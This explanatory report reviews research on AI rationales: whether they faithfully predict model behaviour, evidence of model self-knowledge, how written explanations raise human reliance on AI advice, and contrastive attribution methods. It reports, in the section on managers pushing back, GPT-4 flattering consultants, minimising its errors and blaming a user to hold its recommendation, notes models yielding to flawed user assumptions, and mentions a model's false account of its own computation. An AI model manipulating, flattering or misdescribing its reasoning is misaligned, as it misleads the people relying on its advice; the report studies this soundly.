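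In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. The code named two quantities "max" and "min", but its results could be higher than "max". When the investigator changed only these names, to "a" and "b", the number of responses with the error fell from 26 out of 30 to one, showing that the original names had misled the model.

CHIVE's design suits advice better than a single answer to a nearby case, because it can handle free text and the repeated responses help separate a real effect from chance. But the explanations come from the investigator, so CHIVE doesn't directly measure whether the rationales models normally write are faithful.

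Karvonen and colleagues used the edits to test other ways of explaining a model. A strong predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and estimated whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It scored 0.814, which is the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen edit that changed the behaviour above one that didn't. With access to any of three tools that interpret a model's internal numbers, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812.

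The output of these tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never stated that the feature caused the behaviour. One tool's output stated this in only 0.6% of the cases where there was a causal link. Attention maps also don't show whether a feature caused the behaviour.

In the test with moral judgements, the researchers also asked each model whether removing the user's opinion would change its own verdict. Without special training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model always answered yes, and the 397-billion-parameter model always answered no. After training on tens of thousands of tested edits, the smaller model answered yes in 82% of the cases where the verdict would change and 9% of those where it wouldn't, while the larger one still rarely answered yes.

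Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

### Do models know something about themselves?

A rationale might help a predictor because it reveals the model's own criteria, or because any sensible discussion of the case would. To tell these apart, Mayne and colleagues replaced each rationale with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer to the same question. The predictors then used the replacement to predict the original model's answer to the nearby case.

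| Family | Normalised gain, own rationale | Normalised gain, borrowed rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own rationales made its answers easier to predict than borrowed ones did, even when the borrowed ones came from stronger models. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had only recently joined, while Claude stressed that her pay and post were low for her age and degree. In a similar case, where the employee had been at the firm longer and had a higher degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that the employee would stay and Claude again predicted that the employee would leave. All five predictors got each model's second answer right when given that model's own rationale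 and wrong when given the other's.

Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about their own decisions that an outsider can't get from the questions and the models' answers. The Gemma models also showed the advantage even though they write no reasoning trace, so access to a private trace can't fully explain it.

The advantage is small, however, since rationales borrowed from other models delivered between 88% and 95% of the gain. This may be because different models use similar criteria, or because a sensible rationale helps prediction whichever model wrote it. Hong and Roth found a larger gap in their reading-comprehension study, where Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2.

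A model could have the remaining advantage without inspecting its own workings. Each borrowed rationale was written to explain its writer's own answer, not the original model's. If training gave GPT-5.2 a strong association between short service and leaving, that association would affect both its predictions and its reasons, so its reasons would fit its own predictions best. In their summary, Mayne and colleagues accept that models may simply have learned facts about themselves during training.

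Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of a link between behaviour and explanation in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained a Qwen model to state how its answer would change if someone removed a hint from the question. The training examples described the model's behaviour before this training began, but the training changed some of its answers, so the examples became slightly out of date.

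Where the model's old and new behaviour differed, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, although one would expect it to repeat the outdated explanations. The figures were 82% for moral judgements and 63% for explaining when it would refuse a request. This effect, which Guo and colleagues call introspective coupling, appeared only when the training also kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones.

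Guo and colleagues then copied internal quantities from one prompt's run into another's. Copies that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, so the explanation seems to reuse part of the computation that produces the answer. After the model had learned to answer a set of nonsense questions, it also correctly described how hints affected those answers 90.5% of the time, though it had not been trained to explain them.

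In a different test, Karvonen and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 8 billion parameters, to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. Given the same training examples, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. A model that could consult its own workings should have done better than the other model. The researchers suggest that their more varied prompts may need more training data before an advantage appears.

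Both results can be true. Guo and colleagues trained each model on one narrow task with a known cue, and showed that a model can learn to report on itself in that task. Commercial chatbots write rationales on many subjects, and the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured is weak evidence that those rationales draw on anything internal to the model.

### From employee records to strategy

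A rationale can predict a model's answers well without describing how the model computes them, as with Claude's false account of its addition. Karvonen and colleagues say that their explanations are claims about the model's behaviour, not about its internal computation or the training that led to it. A claim about behaviour is enough for a director who wants to know whether the advice would change if the designers left, but not for a researcher who wants to know how the model weighs designers against costs.

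Strategic advice is also much harder to predict than the choices in these tests. An employee record has 11 features, and the model gives one of two answers. Even there, rationales became less useful as the differences between cases grew. Two manufacturers can differ in dozens of ways, and the advice to each may run to several pages and include conditions. Mayne and colleagues regard free text as an open problem for their measure. The measure also compares single answers, so a rationale can't receive credit for disclosing that a choice was arbitrary.

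The leaning towards differentiation that Romasanta and colleagues found would also inflate prediction scores. If the model recommended distinctive products to 95 of 100 other firms, a predictor that always answered "distinctive" would score 0.95 without reading any rationale.

Now suppose the predictor reads the sentence about the designers and believes it. It predicts low prices for the 20 firms that have no skills that are hard to copy, but the model recommended low prices to only two of those. The predictor gets those 2 right, along with 77 of the other 80 firms, for which it still predicts "distinctive". Its accuracy falls to 0.79, and the normalised gain is −0.16 divided by 0.05, or −3.2. The size of that number mostly reflects the small denominator, but the gain is negative because the rationale made the advice look more dependent on the firm's circumstances than it was.

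## What does a written rationale do to the judgement of the person advised?

A written rationale usually makes people follow the AI's advice more often, whether the advice is right or wrong. Whether their decisions improve depends largely on how often the AI is right and how well they would have judged alone. Some experiments have found small gains, but in a field experiment on screening innovations, adding rationales removed the benefit of the advice alone. The experiments measured people's decisions and did not test whether the rationales faithfully described how the AI reached its advice.

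### Following right advice and following wrong advice

A managing director who agrees with an adviser nine times out of ten may have an excellent adviser or may have stopped checking the advice. To distinguish these cases, researchers count agreement with right advice and agreement with wrong advice separately.

Imagine that 100 managing directors each ask a model to choose between two strategies, and that somebody knows which choice is right for each firm. The model is right for 75 firms and wrong for 25. In this invented example, adding a rationale has the following effect:

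| | Advice only | Advice with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who follow right advice (out of 75) | 60 | 69 |
| Directors who follow wrong advice (out of 25) | 15 | 21 |
| Total agreement | 75 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 73 |

With only two options, a director who rejects wrong advice makes the right choice, so the bare advice leads to 70 correct decisions: 60 from following right advice and 10 from rejecting wrong advice. Adding the rationale raises over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that directors follow, from 60% to 84%. The directors become worse at telling good advice from bad, since they now follow both at similar rates. They still make three more correct decisions, because right advice is more common than wrong advice.

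If the adviser is right in a share $a$ of cases, and the rationale raises the rate at which people follow right advice by $\Delta_r$ and wrong advice by $\Delta_w$, then:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = a\,\Delta_r - (1-a)\,\Delta_w$$

The net gain here is 0.75 × 0.12 − 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.03, or three more correct decisions in every 100. If the model were right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would result in six fewer correct decisions in every 100. The gains and losses cancel out when the model is right two thirds of the time. Nobody knows how often models are right about strategy, so nobody can say whether their strategic advice is above or below that threshold.

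*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations can both help and harm diagnosis, based on 3,855 decisions by 257 medical students. Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports that explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the net gain would be about 1.9 points. The 2025 version reports a larger gain of 6.3 points when the AI was right, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

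### Screening innovations for MIT Solve

Judging a new venture resembles strategy more than diagnosis does, because much of it is a matter of opinion. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested rationales on real entries to a contest run by MIT Solve, a platform that funds social entrepreneurs. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether each of 48 health care innovations met the minimum standard for the next round. An earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, describes 72 of the evaluators as experts and 156 as community screeners.

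The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions:

- no help from AI
- a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry
- the recommendation with a written rationale.

Evaluators who saw GPT-4's recommendations were 19% more likely to agree with them, especially when GPT-4 recommended rejection. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a technology firm's summary of the newest version of the study, puts agreement at roughly 75% in both AI conditions and 54% without AI. The 54% is how often people who never saw the recommendation happened to reach the same verdict, which is not far above the 50% that coin tosses would produce.

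The rationales therefore did not change overall agreement much, but they changed which advice people followed. The earlier draft separates objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts, from subjective ones, which depended on their opinion. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective grounds, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they also saw a rationale. On objective grounds, the rationale made no significant difference. Both results held for experts and non-experts. Choosing between low prices and distinctive products is mostly a subjective judgement, so the first result is the more worrying one for the managing director.

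Lane and colleagues measured the quality of the decisions by comparing them with the verdicts of four human experts. In the 2025 conference paper, evaluators with AI advice did better than those without it, with or without rationales, but rationales gave no improvement over bare recommendations. The newest version no longer reports a benefit for advice with rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that bare recommendations improve decisions "whereas narrative explanations do not, despite inducing higher compliance".

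With rationales, evaluators rejected substantially more ideas that the experts would have passed. According to Okoone, they also passed fewer ideas that the experts would have rejected. An overall accuracy score would partly hide this shift, because one kind of error replaced the other. The shift matters in early screening because a rejected idea may never be reconsidered, while a weak idea that passes can still be rejected in a later round. Okoone reports that the researchers think a bias towards rejection might be welcome in fraud detection.

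The newest version also finds that rationales reduced "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice. This seems to conflict with the earlier draft, where people who clicked around more while considering an objective rejection were more likely to override it, particularly when they had a rationale. But the draft's result covers all overrides, including mistaken ones, and the people who clicked more may already have doubted the advice. Both results could hold if rationales helped a few careful readers find fault with the advice but persuaded many others not to look for faults.

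In these results, a "wrongly rejected" idea is one that four experts liked, not one that later succeeded. If GPT-4 sometimes judged better than the experts, some of the apparent errors were good decisions. The comparison suggests only that these evaluators would have done better with the recommendation alone, and it gives no reason to prefer unaided judgement to advice with a rationale.

### What happens when a manager pushes back?

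The MIT Solve evaluators read a fixed text, whereas a director can question a chatbot about its reasons. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who questioned GPT-4 in this way. They used it to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

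When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 at first gave more statistics to support it. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough, but kept its conclusion. As the questions continued, it used a wider range of tactics, including claiming credibility, making more elaborate arguments and talking about what "we" could achieve together. In some replies it admitted an error but treated it as minor, and in one it blamed the consultant for not supplying financial data.

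The log is good evidence of how GPT-4 replied, but weaker evidence of how the replies affected the consultants' judgement. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with consultants who got different replies. Many of the prompts asked for clarification or justification, so the consultants had requested some of the extra statistics. A model also should defend a correct answer under pressure. Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the whole practice of having humans check AI "is compromised", but a study of one model and one business case cannot support such a broad conclusion.

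Some newer models have the opposite fault. Ozturk Birim and colleagues found that they go along with a manager's flawed assumptions. Neither giving in too easily nor refusing to give in shows the director whether the original advice was sound. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, asking for neutral, academic answers, and having separate AI systems criticise the first one's output.

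### Is the persuasive wording to blame?

Asking for neutral answers would help only if persuasive style causes the over-reliance. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half predicted whether a person's income was above a threshold, and half whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. One group saw no explanation, and the other three saw one that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive style.

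Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. Even with a neutral explanation, people followed the AI significantly more often than with the prediction alone. The increase was only marginally significant for the persuasive style, and it tapered off for the extreme one, perhaps because readers found the exaggeration unconvincing.

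In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues looked separately at right and wrong predictions. When people saw only the prediction, they were noticeably more inclined to follow the AI when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, which may be why people relied on the AI more without becoming more accurate. About 30% of participants did better than the AI when they saw no explanation or a neutral one, compared with about 23% in the two groups that saw persuasive explanations, but this difference could be due to chance.

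With 80 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a gain or loss of two or three points. Unlike a managing director choosing a strategy, the participants also found out quickly after every decision whether they had been right, so they had a chance to learn when to distrust the AI.

### When the reader knows something the model does not

A director often knows things that are not in the prompt. Perhaps three of the kitchen-scale firm's six designers have said in confidence that they plan to leave. A sensible director would then give less weight to advice that depends on the designers. Would a page of reasoning from the model make that adjustment harder?

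Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied a simplified version of this problem with 752 people acting as hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also had a rating for personality fit, which had the largest influence on the correct answer. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They received a small payment for each correct final decision.

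One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The others saw either a brief or an extensive version of the reasoning, adapted from the raw trace of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement before the extra rating | Agreement with the extra rating | Accuracy gained from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
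| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups agreed with the AI less once they had the extra rating, and their accuracy rose a lot. But people who saw the reasoning adjusted less, even though they knew exactly what the AI was missing. Chen and colleagues designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people in the first half and less accurate in the second, which made the additional trust useful at first and harmful later.

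"Crowds out" is a strong description, since even the group with extensive reasoning kept most of the gain. The last column also reflects where each group started. Chen and colleagues report that seeing the reasoning modestly improved decisions in the first half, so part of the 3.2-point shortfall may come from a higher starting point rather than from failing to use the extra rating.

The experiment casts doubt on a popular remedy, recommended by Okoone, of having reviewers record their own assessment before they see the AI's. Every participant did this, and the reasoning still increased agreement. Recording a judgement first may have reduced the effect, but there was no group without that step to compare against.

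Unlike these participants, the director can add the missing fact to the prompt and ask again. This works only if the director realises the fact is relevant and is willing to share it. Chen and colleagues raise the question of whether people notice what they know that an AI does not. Much of what an experienced manager knows about a firm may also be hard to put into a prompt.

### A small gain, and where it came from

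Explanations improved decisions in an experiment on used cars. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether the asking price in 16 advertisements was reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car, and three automotive experts supplied the correct answers. Some participants also saw separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. Half of the participants saw written explanations that argued for the verdicts.

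The researchers selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time. The figures below are percentages of all decisions.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 50.8% | 14.1% | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 53.9% | 15.0% | 63.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 54.1% | 15.9% | 63.1% |
| Separate verdicts as well, all explained | 58.0% | 16.1% | 66.9% |

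Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about 2.9 percentage points on average. The effect was significant in the planned one-sided test but only borderline in a two-sided one. The gain came mostly from people following correct advice more often. The share of wrong advice that they rejected fell slightly, from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A participant who followed the AI every time would have scored about 75%, better than any of the four groups. When people overruled the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. Almost anything that made them follow the AI more often would have improved their scores, including an explanation with no useful content, so Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

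Participants followed the AI's overall verdict more often when its separate verdicts, based on the photographs and the technical details, agreed. This agreement was no reason for extra confidence, because the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether the two agreed or not. A rationale that lists several considerations in favour of distinctive products could also make readers more likely to follow the advice, even if one preference in the model produced them all.

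Disagreement between the two verdicts did not change people's decisions, but some inconsistencies do seem to help. In an experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), cited by Mishra and colleagues, explanations of language models' answers increased people's reliance on them without making people better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But explanations that contradicted themselves reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. The director therefore has reason to check a rationale for contradictions, although finding none proves little, since a rationale for bad advice can also be consistent.

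### Do time and ease of checking make the difference?

Defenders of written rationales can reply that these experiments differ too much to support a general verdict. Cohen, Kraus and colleagues changed their own conclusion for that reason. They first published their experiments under the title *The Persuasion Paradox*, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). People caught the AI's mistakes 16.2% of the time when it gave a fluent written explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right.

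In August 2026 the researchers revised the paper and its title. They now report that the differences in catching mistakes across the four kinds of support just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and conclude that no single kind is best for every task. This result doesn't show that the four kinds work equally well. A gap of 21 points would matter a great deal if it were real, and a larger experiment could settle whether it is.

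Time pressure may explain some of the differences. Lane and colleagues linked over-reliance in the MIT Solve experiment to the mental load of screening many innovations quickly. According to Okoone, they also think rationales might work differently at a later stage, when evaluators have fewer options, more information and better reasons to check. A director choosing a five-year strategy is closer to that later stage.

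But haste can't be the whole explanation, because the used-car experiment made people spend at least 20 seconds on each advertisement, and the hiring experiment made them decide for themselves first. Low stakes might explain more. The people judging cars received a fixed payment however well they did, and those judging candidates earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, so neither group had much reason to study the AI's arguments. None of these experiments tested people making a decision that could ruin their own company.

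How easily people can check the advice probably matters too. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, the researcher Vasconcelos discusses an earlier experiment on reading comprehension. Participants could check the AI's answer by reading the passage or by studying the AI's explanation, and both took the same effort. Most did neither and accepted the answer. Vasconcelos argues that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. By that standard, the working for a sum is a good explanation, because following each step is easier than doing the calculation from scratch.

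Some claims in the manufacturer's rationale are easy to check and others are not. The director can look up the plant's unit costs in the accounts within minutes, but establishing whether rivals could copy the designers' skills is about as hard as deciding whether the firm should choose distinctive products in the first place. Evidence and explanation therefore help in different ways. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a user study of the role each plays in helping people validate a model's fact-checking verdicts. In strategy, the most important claims often cannot be checked against any document.

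Access to the facts is not enough either. In the experiments on cars, incomes and students, people could compare the explanation with the same information the AI had used, yet they still followed as much wrong advice or more. Working out what the facts implied was as hard as the original task.

### Explanations people would rather not read

In the studies so far, readers had little choice about seeing the explanation. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied whether people want one. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, with real loans of $10,000 at stake, and could consult an AI's predictions of who would default. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that roughly 80% chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose explanations when they had the option.

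Participants who earned a bonus when borrowers repaid were more likely than others to look at the prediction but also more likely to avoid the explanation, especially when they knew it might involve race and gender. In a version of the experiment that emphasised checks for fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay did not depend on repayment. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so these participants were apparently avoiding a moral conflict rather than extra reading.

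In Chan's experiment, participants were more likely to overrule the AI's most profitable recommendation when explanations revealed that it penalised women or borrowers who were not white. Rationales in the other experiments had the opposite effect. Chan's explanations disclosed what had driven the prediction, including reasons not to rely on it, whereas most of the rationales in the other experiments argued for the answer. Asking a model to justify its advice would not obviously lead it to mention such reasons.

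People also undervalued explanations in a second experiment, which removed the moral conflict. An AI had labelled a loan as high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew that the label was unreliable if the gap was the reason for it.

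Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only after the researchers had explained the logic to them, and then by 23.7%. The manufacturer's director could make the same mistake after learning that three designers are leaving. The news makes it more important to find out whether the recommendation depended on them, but the director may feel that it makes the model's reasons irrelevant.

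### AI that helps build the reasoning

In the experiments above, the AI supplied the answer and any reasons for it. An AI system can instead help managers develop and test their own argument. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes Aristotle, a system of ten specialised AI assistants built for this purpose. Managers use it to set out a theory of how their strategy would create value, as a chain of causes and effects, and then to test and revise that theory. The director of the kitchen-scale firm might write that good designers will produce distinctive scales, that customers will pay more for them, and that rivals can't copy them quickly. The firm could investigate each of these claims before committing to the strategy.

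The researchers gave 976 managers a strategic problem and randomly assigned them to work alone, with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat, or with a version of Aristotle reduced to three of its ten assistants. All the managers first learned the same method for reasoning about strategy, so the groups without Aristotle also had some structure. Experts then rated the quality of the managers' theories.

GPT-4o improved the average rating modestly but reliably. Aristotle did not improve the average, but it improved the work of experienced managers without making them more confident. Highly educated managers, such as those with doctorates, became more confident without producing better theories, especially with Aristotle. Across all the managers, both forms of AI raised confidence and expectations of success.

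The result for experienced managers is encouraging, because in most of the other experiments people's trust in the AI grew more than their ability to judge its advice. But differences between subgroups often don't replicate, and three assistants may not be a fair test of a system designed for ten. The ratings also measure how good a strategy looked to experts, not how it would have performed. The experiment compared whole systems, so it can't show whether Aristotle helped experienced managers because they did more of the reasoning themselves or because its questions suited people who already knew what to ask.

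## What is a contrastive explanation, and how is one built?

A contrastive explanation states why a model chose one option (the fact) rather than another (the foil), so it leaves out whatever favoured both equally. Researchers have three main ways of producing one, which need different access to the model:

| Method | Result | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Compare how the prompt affects the two options' scores | A number for each word of the prompt | The model's internals, in most versions |
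| Search for a small edit that reverses the choice | A changed prompt that gets the other answer | Repeated queries |
| Ask the model why it rejected the alternative | A written reason | One prompt |

### What the question asks for

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton observes that people can need different explanations of the same event. A peasant may explain a famine in India by the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization cites the government's failure to store enough food. Both can be right, because they have different foils in mind. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why it struck India rather than other countries that also had a drought.

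On Lipton's account, a good answer cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. For example, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. He went to Monash partly because he had good friends there, but he had good friends at Oxford too, so this doesn't explain the choice. An invitation from Monash does explain it, provided that Oxford didn't also invite him.

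Lewis had proposed an easier condition, that the cause of the fact would not also have been a cause of the foil. Lipton objects that the Monash invitation would meet this condition even if Oxford had also invited Lewis, but it clearly wouldn't then explain why he chose Monash over Oxford.

The manufacturer's rationale has the same weakness. The designers are a reason to make distinctive products and would not have been a reason to cut prices, so they meet Lewis's condition. But the firm's low-cost plant is a similar reason to compete on price. A rationale that mentions only the designers doesn't explain why the model gave them more weight than the plant.

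A contrast can also make an explanation more useful. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of causes would include many that the car needs to run, and removing one of those might only stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally directs attention to the fault.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people ask for contrastive explanations even when they leave the foil unstated. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

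Miller's claim that people request only contrastive explanations is probably too strong. The survey reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree. They think people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, but also ask plain "why" questions out of curiosity. A director who expected low prices and asks why the model recommended something else is asking a contrastive question, but one who just wants to know how the model arrives at its advice may not be.

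*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) treats a contrastive question as a filter on a full explanation. BDI agents are programs that choose actions from an explicit tree of goals, conditions and preferences. In one example, an agent with the goal of getting coffee fetches its own staff card to get into the kitchen. Asked why, it gives six factors, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that it prefers kitchen coffee to the shop's. Asked why it fetched its own card rather than borrowing someone else's, it gives two: its own card was available, and it preferred to use it.

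### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A contrastive explanation compares two outcomes, for example by explaining why a model recommended distinctive products rather than low prices. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, such as one that would have led the model to recommend low prices.

The distinction is hard to see when there are only two options, because any change that stops the model from recommending distinctive products also makes it recommend low prices. A single experiment therefore seems to answer both questions. If there were a third option, such as making scales only for professional bakers, deleting the designers from the prompt might lead the model to recommend that instead. The director would learn that the designers mattered, but not why the model had preferred distinctive products to low prices.

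Even with two options, a counterfactual explanation can differ from a contrastive one. For example, adding a sentence about a large government bonus for the cheapest producer might reverse the advice. If it did, citing the bonus would be a correct counterfactual explanation, but it would reveal little about which facts in the original prompt favoured distinctive products.

### Where the foil comes from

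The simplest source of a foil is the user. The director named both strategies, so the foil to distinctive products is low prices.

If the user names no alternative, a program can use the model's second choice. This works well when the options form a fixed list. But when a language model writes freely, the second most probable word after "You should compete on" might be "unique", which expresses the same strategy as the most probable word. Someone then has to look further down the ranking for a word that would lead to different advice.

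The remaining option is to guess the foil from the question, but the guess can be wrong. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered, "because that's where the money is". He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed them at all. Similarly, a director who asks "Why distinctive products?" might be comparing them with low prices, a mixture of the two, or carrying on as before.

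Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, use Sutton's reply to introduce a study of how people make this guess. They wrote 15 short scenarios, each ending in an action and a question about it, such as why Sally opened the window. About 50 people chose which of three foils the questioner had in mind. Three other groups of about 50 saw the same scenarios and answered different questions about the alternatives:

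| Question | Correlation with the choice of foil |
|---|---|
| What could happen next? (asked before they knew what happened) | 0.58 |
| Which alternative is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

People therefore seem to infer the foil from what they would have expected in hindsight. For example, when people learn that Sally opened the window, they may think she wanted cooler air, so turning on the air conditioning becomes a more likely alternative than it was before.

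Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models, 50 times per scenario. Llama 3.1 70B's most common choice matched the human participants' in 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. The other two models, each with 7 billion parameters, matched in six and five, about what random guessing among three foils would achieve. GPT-5.2's judgements of what could have happened instead explained 37% of the variation in its choice of foils, compared with 67% for people.

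The models had to reply with a single letter and could not reason first, so they might do better in ordinary use. Fifteen scenarios are also too few to show that Llama is better at this than GPT-5.2. But even the better models chose a different foil from most people in at least a fifth of the scenarios, which supports Besch and Gerstenberg's advice to state the foil when questioning a chatbot.

If the user doesn't name a foil, Winikoff's program works out the answer for every valid foil and includes any factor that appears in at least one of those answers. This avoids guessing the wrong foil but makes the explanation longer. A system could instead predict the foil from a model of what the user would have chosen.

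### Comparing the two options' scores

Ordinary input attribution identifies which parts of the input raised the score of the word the model picked. Much of the result concerns grammar. In an example from Yin and Neubig (2022), *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, the model GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution traces this choice mostly to "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing" but would fit "crying" or "walking" equally well.

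Yin and Neubig therefore attribute the difference between two scores. With "crying" as the foil, the important word is "dog". With "walking" as the foil, it is "stop", because people more often want to stop barking than walking. The calculation starts from a gradient:

$$g^*(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents its $i$-th token, $y_t$ is the word the model chose, $y_f$ is the foil and $q$ is the model's score for a word. The gradient $g^*(x_i)$ is another list, which records how the gap between the two scores would respond to a tiny change in each number in $x_i$. There are two ways to reduce it to a single value for the token:

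$$S^*_{GN}(x_i) = \lVert g^*(x_i) \rVert_1 \qquad\qquad S^*_{GI}(x_i) = g^*(x_i) \cdot x_i$$

The first adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so it shows how sensitive the gap is to the token but not which word the token favours. The second multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the vector that represents the token, then adds up the products. The sum is positive for tokens that favour the chosen word and negative for those that favour the foil.

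With signed scores like these, the contrast is a simple subtraction. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) writes it as the attribution for the chosen word minus the attribution for the foil. Suppose the director's prompt also mentions a growing market and calls the six designers "design staff". In this invented example, the two phrases add these amounts to the scores:

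| Phrase | Distinctive products | Low prices | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| growing market | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| design staff | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

An ordinary attribution for "distinctive" ranks the growing market first, with a score of 1.5 against 1.2 for the design staff. The contrastive attribution gives the market 0 and the design staff 1.0. The market scores 0 because, like the friends in Lewis's example, it was just as good a reason for the alternative.

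The subtraction also matches how the scores become probabilities. Under the softmax formula, the ratio between two words' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{p_t}{p_f} = e^{\,z_t - z_f}$$

Adding 1.5 to both scores doesn't change the ratio of the chosen word's probability to the foil's, but adding 1.0 more to the chosen word's score than to the foil's multiplies that ratio by about 2.7.

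Contrasts can also be negative. If "low unit costs" adds 0.1 to distinctive products and 0.7 to low prices, its difference is −0.6. Lipton left open how to explain a choice when some differences favor it and others count against it. An attribution deals with this by giving each difference a size and a sign, so the director can see that the plant counted against the recommendation, but by less than the designers counted for it.

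These numbers can leave a lot unexplained. In the first example of the manufacturer's advice, the model gave "distinctive" a probability of 0.85 and "price" 0.10, so the scores differed by the natural logarithm of 8.5, or about 2.14. If contributions added up, the three phrases would account for 0.4 of that. The other 1.74 could come from the rest of the prompt or from the model's general leaning towards differentiation, which Shapley values also leave out.

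Yin and Neubig also adapt leave-one-out, which needs no gradients, to measure how erasing a token changes the gap:

$$S^*_E(x_i) = \big(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big) - \big(q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big)$$

The symbol $x_{\neg i}$ stands for the prompt without token $i$. This version measures a real change instead of estimating one, but it requires a new run of the model for every token. Gradients for the whole prompt take one forward and one backward pass, but only someone with access to the model's internals can compute them.

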